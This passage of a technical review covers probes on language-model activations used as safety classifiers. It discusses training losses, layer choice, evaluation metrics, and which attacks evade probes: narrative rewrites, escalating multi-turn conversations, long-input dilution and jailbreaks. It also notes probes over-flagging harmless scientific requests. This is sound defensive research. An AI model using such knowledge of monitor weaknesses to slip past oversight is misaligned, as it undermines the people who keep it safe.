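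Such conflicts may arise partly because the combination rule affects what the probe learns. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts at the same layer. The direction computed from last-token activations was nearly at right angles to the one computed from the maximum over all tokens, and removing the first left the second almost intact. The activations seem to contain several usable signals, with each rule selecting a different one.

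This makes it risky to train a probe with one rule and use it with another. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention and then scored texts with MultiMax, its weighted test error was 21.9%, compared with 3.5% for an attention probe scored the way it was trained. But switching to MultiMax made little difference for a probe trained with rolling attention, whose error was 2.5% instead of 2.6%.

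### Training a score that works mid-response

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to the training of their probe. The first smooths the scores. During training, they replace each token's logit with the average over that token and the 15 before it:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16$$

A sliding window mean, or SWiM, averages each token's score with those of the 15 tokens before it. One token at +5 among fifteen at −1 gives an average of −0.63, so an isolated spike doesn't look harmful. Three such tokens bring the average to +0.13. Training skips the positions before the sixteenth token because the window isn't yet full. If a text has fewer than 16 tokens, SWiM averages all their scores to make one prediction.

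The second change concerns the loss. Each position has its own cross-entropy loss $\ell$ against the exchange's label $y$, but the positions with the highest scores count most:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t \,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ is a constant temperature, like the one Hinton used to flatten the teacher model's probabilities. With a very small $\tau$, only the highest-scoring position counts, and with a very large one, all positions count equally. The researchers set $\tau$ to 1.

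Suppose the smoothed logits at four positions are −4, −3, 2 and 3, as they might be in a response that starts out harmless and becomes dangerous.

| Smoothed logit | Weight | Loss if the label is "harmful" | Loss if the label is "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0007 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.0018 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.268 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Unweighted mean | | 1.81 | 1.31 |
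| Weighted loss | | 0.08 | 2.79 |

If the label is "harmful", the unweighted mean loss is 1.81. Nearly all of it comes from the first two positions, where the low scores were correct because nothing dangerous had appeared yet. Training on the unweighted mean would push those scores up. The weighted loss is 0.08, and with the weights held fixed, the gradient at the first position shrinks from about 0.25 to 0.0007.

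Suppose the same opening appears in a harmless exchange. If every position there has a similarly low score, the weights are roughly equal, so the opening counts and the "harmless" label lowers its score further. Since harmful exchanges barely affect that score, the probe learns to score the opening as harmless instead of settling at 0.5.

Giving every position in a harmful exchange a low score would not keep the loss low, because the weights are relative. If all four positions scored −4, each would get a weight of 0.25 and the loss would be 4.02. Training would then raise the scores, most easily at tokens that rarely occur in harmless exchanges.

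The weights also penalize false alarms heavily. With a "harmless" label, the four logits in the table give a weighted loss of 2.79, more than twice the unweighted mean. In a harmless response with 999 positions at −4 and one at 3, the one at 3 gets 52% of the weight. This suits a system in which one flag is enough to cut off a response. The weights must depend on the logit's sign as well as its size. Otherwise, the confident −4 at the start of the harmful response would dominate, and the loss would be 2.77.

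The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues uses similar weights, but applies them to the scores and makes one prediction per text. On the four logits above, the combined score is 2.72 and the loss is 0.06, so the two methods behave similarly in this example. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead compute a loss at each position, where the deployed probe will have to give a score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which compares several of these designs, treats SWiM as a softer version of taking the highest-scoring window.

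In deployment, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replace the sliding mean with an exponential moving average, because it stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. They didn't try training with the moving average, so the deployed probe smooths its scores a little differently than it did in training.

They tested both changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe with neither change had the highest attack success rate, which is the share of harmful attempts that get past the classifier. Either change alone lowered this rate, and the two together lowered it most. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows gave worse results.

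They also tried a loss that Sharma and colleagues had proposed for streaming classifiers. It replaces the probability at each position with the highest probability so far, because the system doesn't resume a response after stopping it. But then only the highest-scoring position affects the weights, which can make training difficult. A variant starts with ordinary probabilities and gradually shifts to the running maximum. Both versions did worse than the softmax-weighted loss with smoothing.

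### Which layers to use

The probe in those tests used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and joined their activations into one vector. It missed about 1.4% of attacks, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

Most other groups chose a single layer. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, after testing probes on held-out parts of their synthetic training data. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then slowly fell. Tillman and Mossing found the best layer about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through Gemini and list the lack of an all-layer comparison among their limitations. In early experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, probes remained good up to the last layer. The best single layer evidently varies with the model and the task. A probe on all layers avoids this choice, but for Gemma 3 27B it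 has 62 times as many weights as a single-layer probe.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, let the probe learn which layers matter. Their probe combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines those vectors across layers. They tried three ways of doing this on Llama 3.2 3B. Direct pooling takes the mean or maximum. A scoring gate learns one importance score for each token and each layer. Multi-head attention also lets tokens, and then layers, exchange information before pooling.

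| Method | Added parameters | Trained and tested on ToxicChat | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 |

The scores are F1 percentages, which reflect both missed cases and wrong flags. WildGuardMix is a larger public collection of harmful and harmless requests. Learned weights helped in both settings, and helped more when the test data came from a different source. However, each method changed how it handled both tokens and layers, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the layers. The 35 million parameters are also more than 1% of the monitored model's size, whereas a linear probe adds almost nothing.

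### Asking the monitored model a question first

Another approach is to make the monitored model gather the relevant information at one token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues append an instruction to check the conversation for information enabling biological harm, with a warning that it may be disguised as fiction or hidden behind code words. The appended text ends partway through the model's answer, just before the verdict. The probe uses the activations of the final token, where the model has to be ready to produce "harmful" or "not harmful".

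Their suffix probe performed about as well as the EMA probe but used more compute, because the monitored model has to process the extra text. They assume an overhead of 3%, compared with 0.1% for the EMA probe. Processing the extra text can also delay the response. Using a suffix probe during a response would require running the question again at every check.

Tillman and Mossing call this prompted probing. They tested it on harassment, violence, wrong factual answers and the sentiment of film reviews. It beat a probe on the last token of the unmodified text, with the largest advantage when there were few training examples. Stating the task both before and after the passage helped only slightly more, and it takes much more computation when monitoring several categories. Suppose there are ten categories, a conversation of 2,000 tokens and a 50-token question for each category. With the question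 only at the end, the model can process the conversation once and add the ten questions, for 2,500 tokens in all. With a different instruction at the start for each category, it has to reprocess the conversation every time, for at least 20,500 tokens.

Even the version that uses less compute loses much of the probe's efficiency advantage. Tillman and Mossing convert the conversation to plain text before adding the question, so the model must process all of it again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues add their question to the original conversation, so they can reuse the earlier computation.

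Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also copied the model's last layer and trained the copy to complete the same appended question, while the original layer continued to serve users. Both use the same earlier layers, so the classifier only adds the computation for one extra layer and the question. They assume an overhead of 4.25%. This classifier performed about as well as a separate one that uses 25% as much compute as the monitored model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one.

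The partly retrained models did worse than fully trained classifiers with similar test scores on data like their training set. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think starting from a larger model helped the partly retrained models generalise to unfamiliar attacks. If so, a developer who chose a design only by how well it fit synthetic training data could reject the better one.

### Choosing among random seeds and designs

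Probes that contain a neural network can perform differently depending on the random weights they start training from. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.008 on average, but by only 0.003 for a typical design, and it slightly raised the error for one design. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they picked, but they couldn't identify it from the validation data.

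The choice of design mattered more. With median seeds, the error was 0.064 for the linear mean probe and 0.025 for the best design (0.027 in the paper's appendix). Poor training of the linear probe may explain part of this gap. On public datasets with a Gemma model, the paper's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, had reached 0.94 in earlier work. The paper attributes this difference to training settings tuned for much larger probes. The cyberattack probes may have had the same problem, so the comparison probably understates what a well-trained linear probe can do.

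They also automated the search for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve produced and tested about 2,500 designs. Early on, it independently found MultiMax with learned weights for the heads. The final design takes both the highest and lowest values across the text and adds learned gates and several penalties on the weights.

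Kramár and colleagues report that the search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect score. The improvement is smaller in their main results, where they retrained the designs on the final data and the weighted test error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a reduction of 28%. They acknowledge the shortfall and suspect that some early gains during the search came from lucky seeds. The final design was also no better than the human-designed rolling attention probe, which did better 51% of the time when the researchers resampled their 100 seeds.

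All of the probes trained on short prompts, but AlphaEvolve's search also used feedback on errors on long prompts, an advantage the other designs lacked. This makes the evolved design's good results on long prompts weaker evidence that it generalises to unseen lengths.

### Training on long texts and storing activations

A developer can also deal with dilution by training on long texts directly. Kramár and colleagues did this with an attention probe, and its weighted test error fell to 2.38%. The AlphaEvolve design and the rolling attention probe were almost as accurate, at 2.53% and 2.64%, using better combination rules instead of long training texts. Training on long texts cost 22 times as much. Some of the prompts were about a million tokens long, and at the width of Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for such a prompt take up nearly 11 gigabytes, so a whole dataset can't fit in the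 memory of the chips that train the probe. The team had to write its own software to move data in and out in small batches, and it mixed long and short prompts to keep the training data consistent throughout.

The number of layers largely explains why Kramár and colleagues save activations to disk while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recompute them. Saving activations from a single layer is cheap. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. Saved activations also let Kramár and colleagues train new designs on small machines that couldn't run Gemini, so they could test thousands of designs much faster.

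The combination rule also affects storage. A mean probe needs only one averaged vector per exchange, so at the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, 70,000 exchanges take up about 750 megabytes for one layer and 47 gigabytes for all 62. The SWiM loss needs a score at every token, so each token's vector must be available, which means 1,000 times as much data for exchanges of 1,000 tokens.

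## How closely do probes match the classifiers they are meant to replace?

A developer can compare a finished probe's outputs with the teacher classifier's verdicts to see whether distillation worked, or with correct labels to see whether the probe catches harmful exchanges without flagging harmless ones. A probe can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### Agreement when flags are rare

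Suppose the teacher and the probe screen the same million exchanges. Each flags 1,000, and 600 of those are the same.

| | Probe flags | Probe doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher flags | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Teacher doesn't flag | 400 | 998,600 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The probe and the teacher classifier agree on 999,200 of 1,000,000 exchanges, or 99.92%, but the probe finds only 60% of the exchanges the teacher flags. Overall agreement is high because the teacher flags only 0.1% of exchanges, so a program that never flagged anything would still agree with it 99.9% of the time.

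Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two classifiers would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated classifiers with the same flag rates, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e = 0.001^2 + 0.999^2 = 0.998002$, so $\kappa = 0.001198 / 0.001998 \approx 0.60$. The program that never flags anything has a kappa of 0. When both classifiers flag the same share $r$ of traffic, and a share $s$ of each one's flags are also flagged by the other, the formula reduces to $(s-r)/(1-r)$. When $r$ is small, this is almost exactly $s$, which is why kappa and the share of flags found are both 0.60 in this example.

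Kappa is a poor measure for a probe that only selects which exchanges to send to the teacher, because such a probe can flag far more exchanges than the teacher does and still be useful. Suppose it flags 50,000 exchanges, including 950 of the 1,000 that the teacher flags. Raw agreement falls to 95.1% and kappa to about 0.04, but this probe is much more useful in a cascade than the one in the table. The relevant figures for a cascade are the share of the teacher's flags that the probe catches and the share of all traffic that it flags.

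These numbers don't measure how many harmful exchanges the probe catches. With the same agreement and kappa, it could catch all of them or none. Suppose 100 of the million exchanges are harmful, and the teacher's 1,000 flags include 90 of them. The probe would catch all 100 if those 90 were among the 600 shared flags and the other 10 were among the 400 that only the probe flagged. It would catch none if the 90 were among the 400 that only the teacher flagged and the probe also missed the other 10.

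Measuring agreement on real traffic also takes a lot of data. In a random sample of 10,000 exchanges, the teacher would flag about ten. If the probe caught six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of teacher flags it catches would run from about 26% to 88%. Narrowing that interval to about three percentage points either way would take around 1,000 teacher flags, so the teacher would have to run on a million exchanges.

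### Comparing scores

Kappa compares verdicts, so it changes whenever the developer moves a threshold. Rank correlation compares the scores behind the verdicts. Each classifier ranks the exchanges from most to least suspicious. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of exchange $i$, and no scores are tied, Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ exchanges is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

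Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. If the probe ranks five exchanges as the teacher does, except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, $\rho$ is 0.8.

On ordinary traffic, rank correlation has the same weakness as raw agreement. If two classifiers ranked the 1,000 most suspicious exchanges in a million identically and the rest in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would be about 0.003. This is because nearly all the ranks belong to harmless exchanges, whose order doesn't matter. Rank correlation is more informative on a set of attacks.

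AUROC compares a classifier's scores with labels. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful exchange above a random harmless one. It is also the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate (the share of harmful cases caught) against the false positive rate, as the developer lowers the threshold and both rates rise from 0 to 1. This area gives every false positive rate equal weight, although no developer could refuse 30% of harmless traffic. A classifier that catches nothing at false positive rates below 1%, and everything above that, has an AUROC of 0.99 but would be useless at the 0.1% rate that Anthropic uses on WildChat.

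Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore restrict the area to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and put them on a logarithmic scale. Scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1, the measure is

$$A_{\log} = \frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} \frac{\mathrm{TPR}(f)}{f}\,df$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}(f)$ is the true positive rate at false positive rate $f$. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% now counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. The classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 gets 0.5 on this scale, and random guessing gets about 0.02. They considered the true positive rate at a single false positive rate, but found it too noisy.

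### Anthropic's comparisons

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this measure to compare probes with fine-tuned classifiers of different sizes, all from the Claude 3 Sonnet family and trained on the same synthetic prompts about biological weapons. The probe with the exponential moving average did better than a classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the monitored model, and worse than one that uses 9%. In their summary, they claim only that the probe is comparable to the 2% classifier. The plain mean probe did worse than even the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6%.

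Those small classifiers may have been weaker than they could have been. Each was trained on an amount of data proportional to its size, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a developer who wanted a classifier that needs little compute to run would train a small model for much longer. They add that longer training, or distillation into a small language model, might make separate classifiers the better choice again. The harmless half of the test included many prompts that only look dangerous, so its false positive rates are higher than ordinary traffic would produce.

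The 2026 study compared its all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers, a small one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one built from an internal model about a third of that size. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran all three on the same roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges they had used to compare training losses, again with thresholds that refuse 0.1% of WildChat. None of these exchanges came from people whose attempts had been used in training. A language model graded each full response against a list of details that would make it dangerous, and an attack failed if the probe or classifier being tested flagged the exchange at any point. The probe let through fewer attacks than the extra-small classifier and almost as few as the small one.

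This is the best evidence that a linear probe can replace a fine-tuned language model, since the attacks came from people and the false positive rate was realistic. But the probe's 1.4% attack success rate is based on only about 100 successful attacks, if all 7,000 exchanges count, and attempts by the same person often resemble each other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also note that the scoring may underestimate attack success. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and setting its threshold on general conversation doesn't prevent this.

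The study doesn't report how the probe compares with its teacher, the classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Sharma and colleagues found that robustness rises with classifier size, so the teacher is probably better than the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The probe could therefore nearly match the Haiku classifier and still fall well short of its teacher.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six test sets that differ from the synthetic training messages, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers in several languages. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, level with fine-tuned or prompted language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and below prompted models of 27 and 70 billion. The mean gives each test set equal weight, though one has 2,984 examples and another has 86.

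At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 can therefore still miss most high-stakes cases, so it is worth checking performance at low false positive rates separately. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

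How closely a probe matches a language model also depends on how much work went into prompting or fine-tuning that model. The researchers tried four prompt templates on each prompted model and kept one for each, because the wording changed the results considerably, especially for the smaller models. Among the fine-tuned models, Gemma 3 12B generalised worse than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers suspect that they hadn't tuned its training settings well enough. A probe may therefore outperform Gemma because Gemma was badly trained.

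GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test text, so the 0.91 measures agreement with GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular idea of high stakes. However, the people who checked the labels by hand sometimes agreed with GPT-4o more than with each other. When human judges differ that much, no single set of labels counts as the truth, and part of any classifier's error is disagreement about what the category means.

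### Google's comparison and its arithmetic

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with prompted Gemini models on cyberattack requests, using a single weighted error across nine test sets. The rolling attention probe they selected for further experiments had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3.71% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

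The paper states that the rolling attention probe, when scored with MultiMax, outperforms all the language models, but the results table gives the probe an error of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro. The introduction more accurately describes the best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro and better than Flash-Lite.

The totals in the table also don't follow from the paper's stated weights, which are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, and 5 for missed attacks. Applied to the nine printed error rates for Flash, with both sets of ordinary traffic weighted at 50, these weights give 3.1%, not the 2.04% in the table. A weight of 2 on each of the five attack sets reproduces all 16 totals to within rounding. The weight meant for two attack sets may have been spread over five. If so, an error on ordinary traffic counted 25 times as much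 as a missed attack in the reported results, rather than ten times as much.

An appendix to the paper reports a second set of results with the same discrepancy. The stated weight for missed attacks is 1, but the totals fit a weight of 0.4.

| Classifier | Published error | Recalculated with the stated weights | Published error with less weight on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 3.1% | 1.32% |
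| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 4.2% | 0.94% |
| Rolling attention probe, scored with MultiMax | 2.50% | 3.6% | 0.95% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 2.64% | 4.2% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 6.7% | 1.78% |

Flash ranks first with either version of the main weights, but the selected probe beats every Gemini model when attacks get less weight. The Gemini error rates are the same in both sets of results because a prompted model that answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold again for the new weights. Its false alarm rate on short ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, while the share of short attacks it missed rose from about 9% to 17%. They abandoned the lower weight on attacks because it led to very high miss rates.

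Whether the probe or the prompted model ranks higher depends on how much a missed attack matters compared with a false alarm. The probe has an advantage because developers can adjust its threshold to suit their priorities. They could do the same with a prompted model if they took probabilities from it, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

Part of the gap between Flash and the selected probe also comes from very few prompts. On 812 very long harmless prompts, Flash raised 6 false alarms and the probe raised 10. With the weights that reproduce the table, that difference of four accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.6 percentage points between them. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide. It is fair to call the probe comparable to Flash, but not better.

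### Which tests involve the teacher

The published scores measure different things, depending on who decided the right answer in the test.

| Study | Who or what supplied the test labels | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | The way the prompts were made, plus an older output classifier for the red-team prompts | Accuracy |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | A language model grading responses against a list of details | Accuracy, as far as the grader is right |
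| McKenzie and colleagues | GPT-4o | Agreement with the model that labelled the training text |
| Kramár and colleagues | Security experts for short attacks and security questions; the source or construction of the text for most other sets | Accuracy |
| Bakker and Louizos | Llama-Guard-3-8B | Agreement with the teacher |

Only Bakker and Louizos compare a probe with the safety classifier it was distilled from. They report AUROCs, which don't show what share of Llama Guard's flags the probe would catch at a low false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues compare probes with Gemini classifiers, but the probes weren't distilled from those classifiers, so the comparison can't measure how much performance is lost in distillation.

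A developer deciding whether to replace an existing classifier with a probe needs to compare the probe's verdicts with both the classifier's verdicts and independent labels on the same exchanges. The developer can then see which of the probe's errors came from the classifier and which arose in distillation.

### When disagreement helps

On the red-team exchanges, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores than the extra-small classifier's did. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe picks up signals the separate classifiers miss, even though all three were trained on the same kind of exchanges.

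The probe seems to pick up information that the Haiku classifier misses. The low correlation between their scores doesn't prove this by itself, because adding random noise to Haiku's scores would also lower the correlation. But noise would make the scores worse at catching attacks, and the probe was nearly as good as Haiku. Averaging the two sets of logits also worked better than using either alone, which is hard to explain if the probe is only a noisy copy of Haiku.

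An attack that fools one classifier may not fool the other. Suppose two classifiers each miss 2% of 7,000 attacks, which is 140. If they miss the same 140, adding the second catches no more attacks, but if their mistakes are independent, only about 3 attacks get past both. Real classifiers fall somewhere in between, because some attacks are hard for any classifier to catch. Flagging whatever either one flags can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless traffic, together they could flag as much as 0.2%. To bring that back to 0.1%, the developer would have to raise both thresholds, which would let some more attacks through.

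Distillation trains the probe to agree with the classifier. A probe that matched the classifier perfectly would save money as a replacement, but it would catch no additional attacks if the two were used together. For a developer who plans to use both, catching attacks that the classifier misses matters more than overall agreement.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the exchanges it scores at 0.8 are harmful, and likewise for other scores. Calibration against a teacher uses the teacher's scores in place of the truth. The developer groups exchanges by the probe's score and averages the teacher's scores in each group. If the teacher averages 0.85 on exchanges that the probe scores at around 0.65, the probe is underestimating the teacher's scores.

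A probe can rank exchanges perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Subtracting 2 from every logit turns a score of 0.88 into 0.5 and a score of 0.5 into 0.12. AUROC and rank correlation don't change, because the order is the same, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss many cases that it used to flag. McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes were imperfectly calibrated. To find the cases a probe was unsure about, they took the scores closest to its median score instead of those closest to 0.5.

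The share of harmful examples in the training set also shifts the logits, as it does with resampling. If half of the training examples are harmful but only one in 10,000 live exchanges is, and nothing else differs, the correct logit for a live exchange is the probe's logit minus $\ln 9{,}999 \approx 9.2$. An exchange that the probe scores at 0.99, a logit of about 4.6, then has a corrected logit of about −4.6, or a probability of about 1%.

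The training loss can distort the scores too. The softmax-weighted loss of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues weights some token positions much more than others, so the score at a given token need not equal the probability that the exchange is harmful.

Developers can ignore calibration for a probe that works alone if they choose the threshold from the false alarm rate on real conversations, as Anthropic did with WildChat, because the threshold then compensates for any constant shift. Calibration matters more when software averages the probe's logits with another classifier's, because logits twice as large as they should be would give the probe twice the intended influence. Developers usually correct this by replacing each logit $z$ with $az + c$ and fitting $a$ and $c$ on held-out exchanges, using the teacher's scores to match the teacher or independent labels to match the truth. This doesn't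 change the ranking if $a$ is positive.

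## On which kinds of request do probes fall short?

Error rates vary widely between kinds of request, which an average doesn't show. Kramár and colleagues used nine test sets, each different in some way from their training data. The table gives the share of harmless prompts each classifier wrongly flagged and the share of attacks it missed. The probe is the rolling attention probe they selected for further experiments, and Flash and Flash-Lite are prompted Gemini 2.5 models.

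| Test set | How the researchers built it | Probe | Flash | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, wrongly flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | Coding requests, with traffic from a different Google product than in training | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | Experts chose questions that resemble attacks | 6.71% | 14.09% | 25.50% |
| Long prompts | Ordinary coding requests joined to whole code repositories | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
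| Multi-turn security conversations | Synthetic conversations that develop like attacks but never become malicious | 11.48% | 19.67% | 14.75% |
| **Attacks, missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | Experts chose and labelled them | 8.58% | 8.58% | 11.37% |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests placed among code repositories | 3.03% | 6.06% | 55.41% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic conversations that start out harmless or ambiguous and escalate | 26.25% | 13.51% | 27.41% |
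| Known jailbreaks | Published jailbreak methods applied to the short attacks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Narrative attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the short attacks as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% | 41.76% |

The probe did better than Flash on four sets, worse on four, and equally well on short attacks. Some of the sets are small. The published rates are consistent with sets of 149 harmless security questions and 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, so one conversation would change the rate for the conversation set by 1.6 percentage points.

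### Long inputs

To build the long prompts, the researchers asked Gemini to name code repositories related to a request, then joined the repositories' contents until the prompt neared Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They put each harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of these long attacks but only 13.69% of short ones. A plain attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks and 9.98% of the short ones. Both probably miss long attacks because they average over the whole text, which dilutes the signal. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and missed 3.03% of the long attacks. Flash missed 6.06%, but the rates are consistent with a set of only 231 attacks, so the difference is about seven prompts.

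Changing the combination rule adds almost no expense. Training the plain attention probe on long prompts also worked, cutting its misses to 1.34%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Using a cheap language model doesn't solve the problem, because Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long attacks.

A low miss rate can also be misleading. The linear probe with a moving average missed 1.73% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts. The probe uses the highest moving average as the score for the whole text, so a longer text has more chances of a stray high score. The researchers had also chosen its threshold on short prompts. A higher threshold for long inputs would reduce the false alarms, but the probe would miss more attacks.

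Anthropic's results provide little evidence about inputs of this length, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues truncated the exchanges in their probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens.

### Conversations that escalate

The selected probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash but flagged fewer harmless conversations. Subtracting the share of harmless conversations flagged from the share of attacks caught is a crude way to account for both.

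| Classifier | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 19.7% | 66.8 |
| Rolling attention probe, scored with MultiMax | 78.0% | 11.5% | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 13.1% | 66.0 |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 73.8% | 11.5% | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72.6% | 14.8% | 57.8 |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 94.6% | 75.4% | 19.2 |

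By this measure, the better probes are close to Flash and Pro. Much of the gap in missed attacks comes from differences in the classifiers' thresholds. The moving-average probe catches the most attacks, but only because it flags most security conversations, whether or not they are attacks.

Multi-turn attacks are hard to detect, and even Flash misses one in seven. Each message may look harmless on its own, so the classifier has to track where the conversation is going. The probes also had little chance to learn this, because only 41 of their 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues had cut down the multi-turn data to balance the mix.

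The obvious remedy is to train the probe on more multi-turn conversations. A language model can write these cheaply, but each escalating conversation needs a harmless counterpart on similar topics. Otherwise, the probe may learn to flag any long discussion of security.

### Stories and known jailbreaks

The largest gap between the probe and Flash is on harmful requests rewritten as stories. Both missed 8.58% of the short attacks in their original form. After the rewriting, Flash missed 20.65% and the probe missed 42.46%.

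A rewrite could lose the harmful request altogether, and a classifier would then be right not to flag it. The researchers therefore had a language model compare the response to each rewrite with the response that a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request. They counted an attack as successful only if its response was at least as harmful as the response to the original.

The combination rule seems to matter too. The rolling attention probe scored with MultiMax missed 22.97% of the stories, nearly matching Flash. A few telling words scattered through a story might be enough to raise the score under MultiMax, but not under the selected probe's ten-token averages. However, with MultiMax the probe also flagged 12.75% of harmless security questions instead of 6.71%. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 14.15% of the stories, but it over-flagged heavily elsewhere.

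The nine sets include no harmless stories, so they can't be used to measure how often each classifier would flag harmless fiction, such as crime novels. A developer who adds harmful stories to the training data should also add harmless ones, for the same reason as with multi-turn conversations.

The probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, even though its training data contained none of them. Among the language models, Flash missed 8.74%, and Pro and Flash-Lite each missed 10.64%. Oddly, the probe missed fewer attacks when they were disguised than in their original form. The disguises may raise the probe's score because harmless users rarely write that way. If so, the probe would also flag harmless requests written in the same style, which the test sets don't include.

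### Harmless requests about dangerous subjects

The probe flagged 6.71% of harmless security questions, the same share as Gemini Pro and less than half of Gemini Flash's 14.09%. The probe probably did this well mainly because its training set included similar questions selected by security experts, while the Gemini models had only a fixed prompt.

Anthropic's probe had the opposite problem. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, though they give no figure. The WildChat threshold doesn't rule this out, because the average refusal rate over general conversation can be low even if the rate for a small group of requests is high. If 1% of conversations are about chemistry or biology, a probe could refuse 5% of those and 0.05% of everything else and still have an overall refusal rate of about 0.1%.

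The researchers suggest writing synthetic examples to train classifiers on where the intended boundary lies, which is cheap for the developer. Raising the threshold would also help scientists, but it would let through more attacks about the same subjects.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on broad collections of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on pairs of requests with the same topic and similar framing, one harmful and one legitimate. AUROC was at least 0.996 on the original task but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. With their original thresholds, the five main probes caught at least 94.3% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 68.6% and 98.6% of the legitimate ones.

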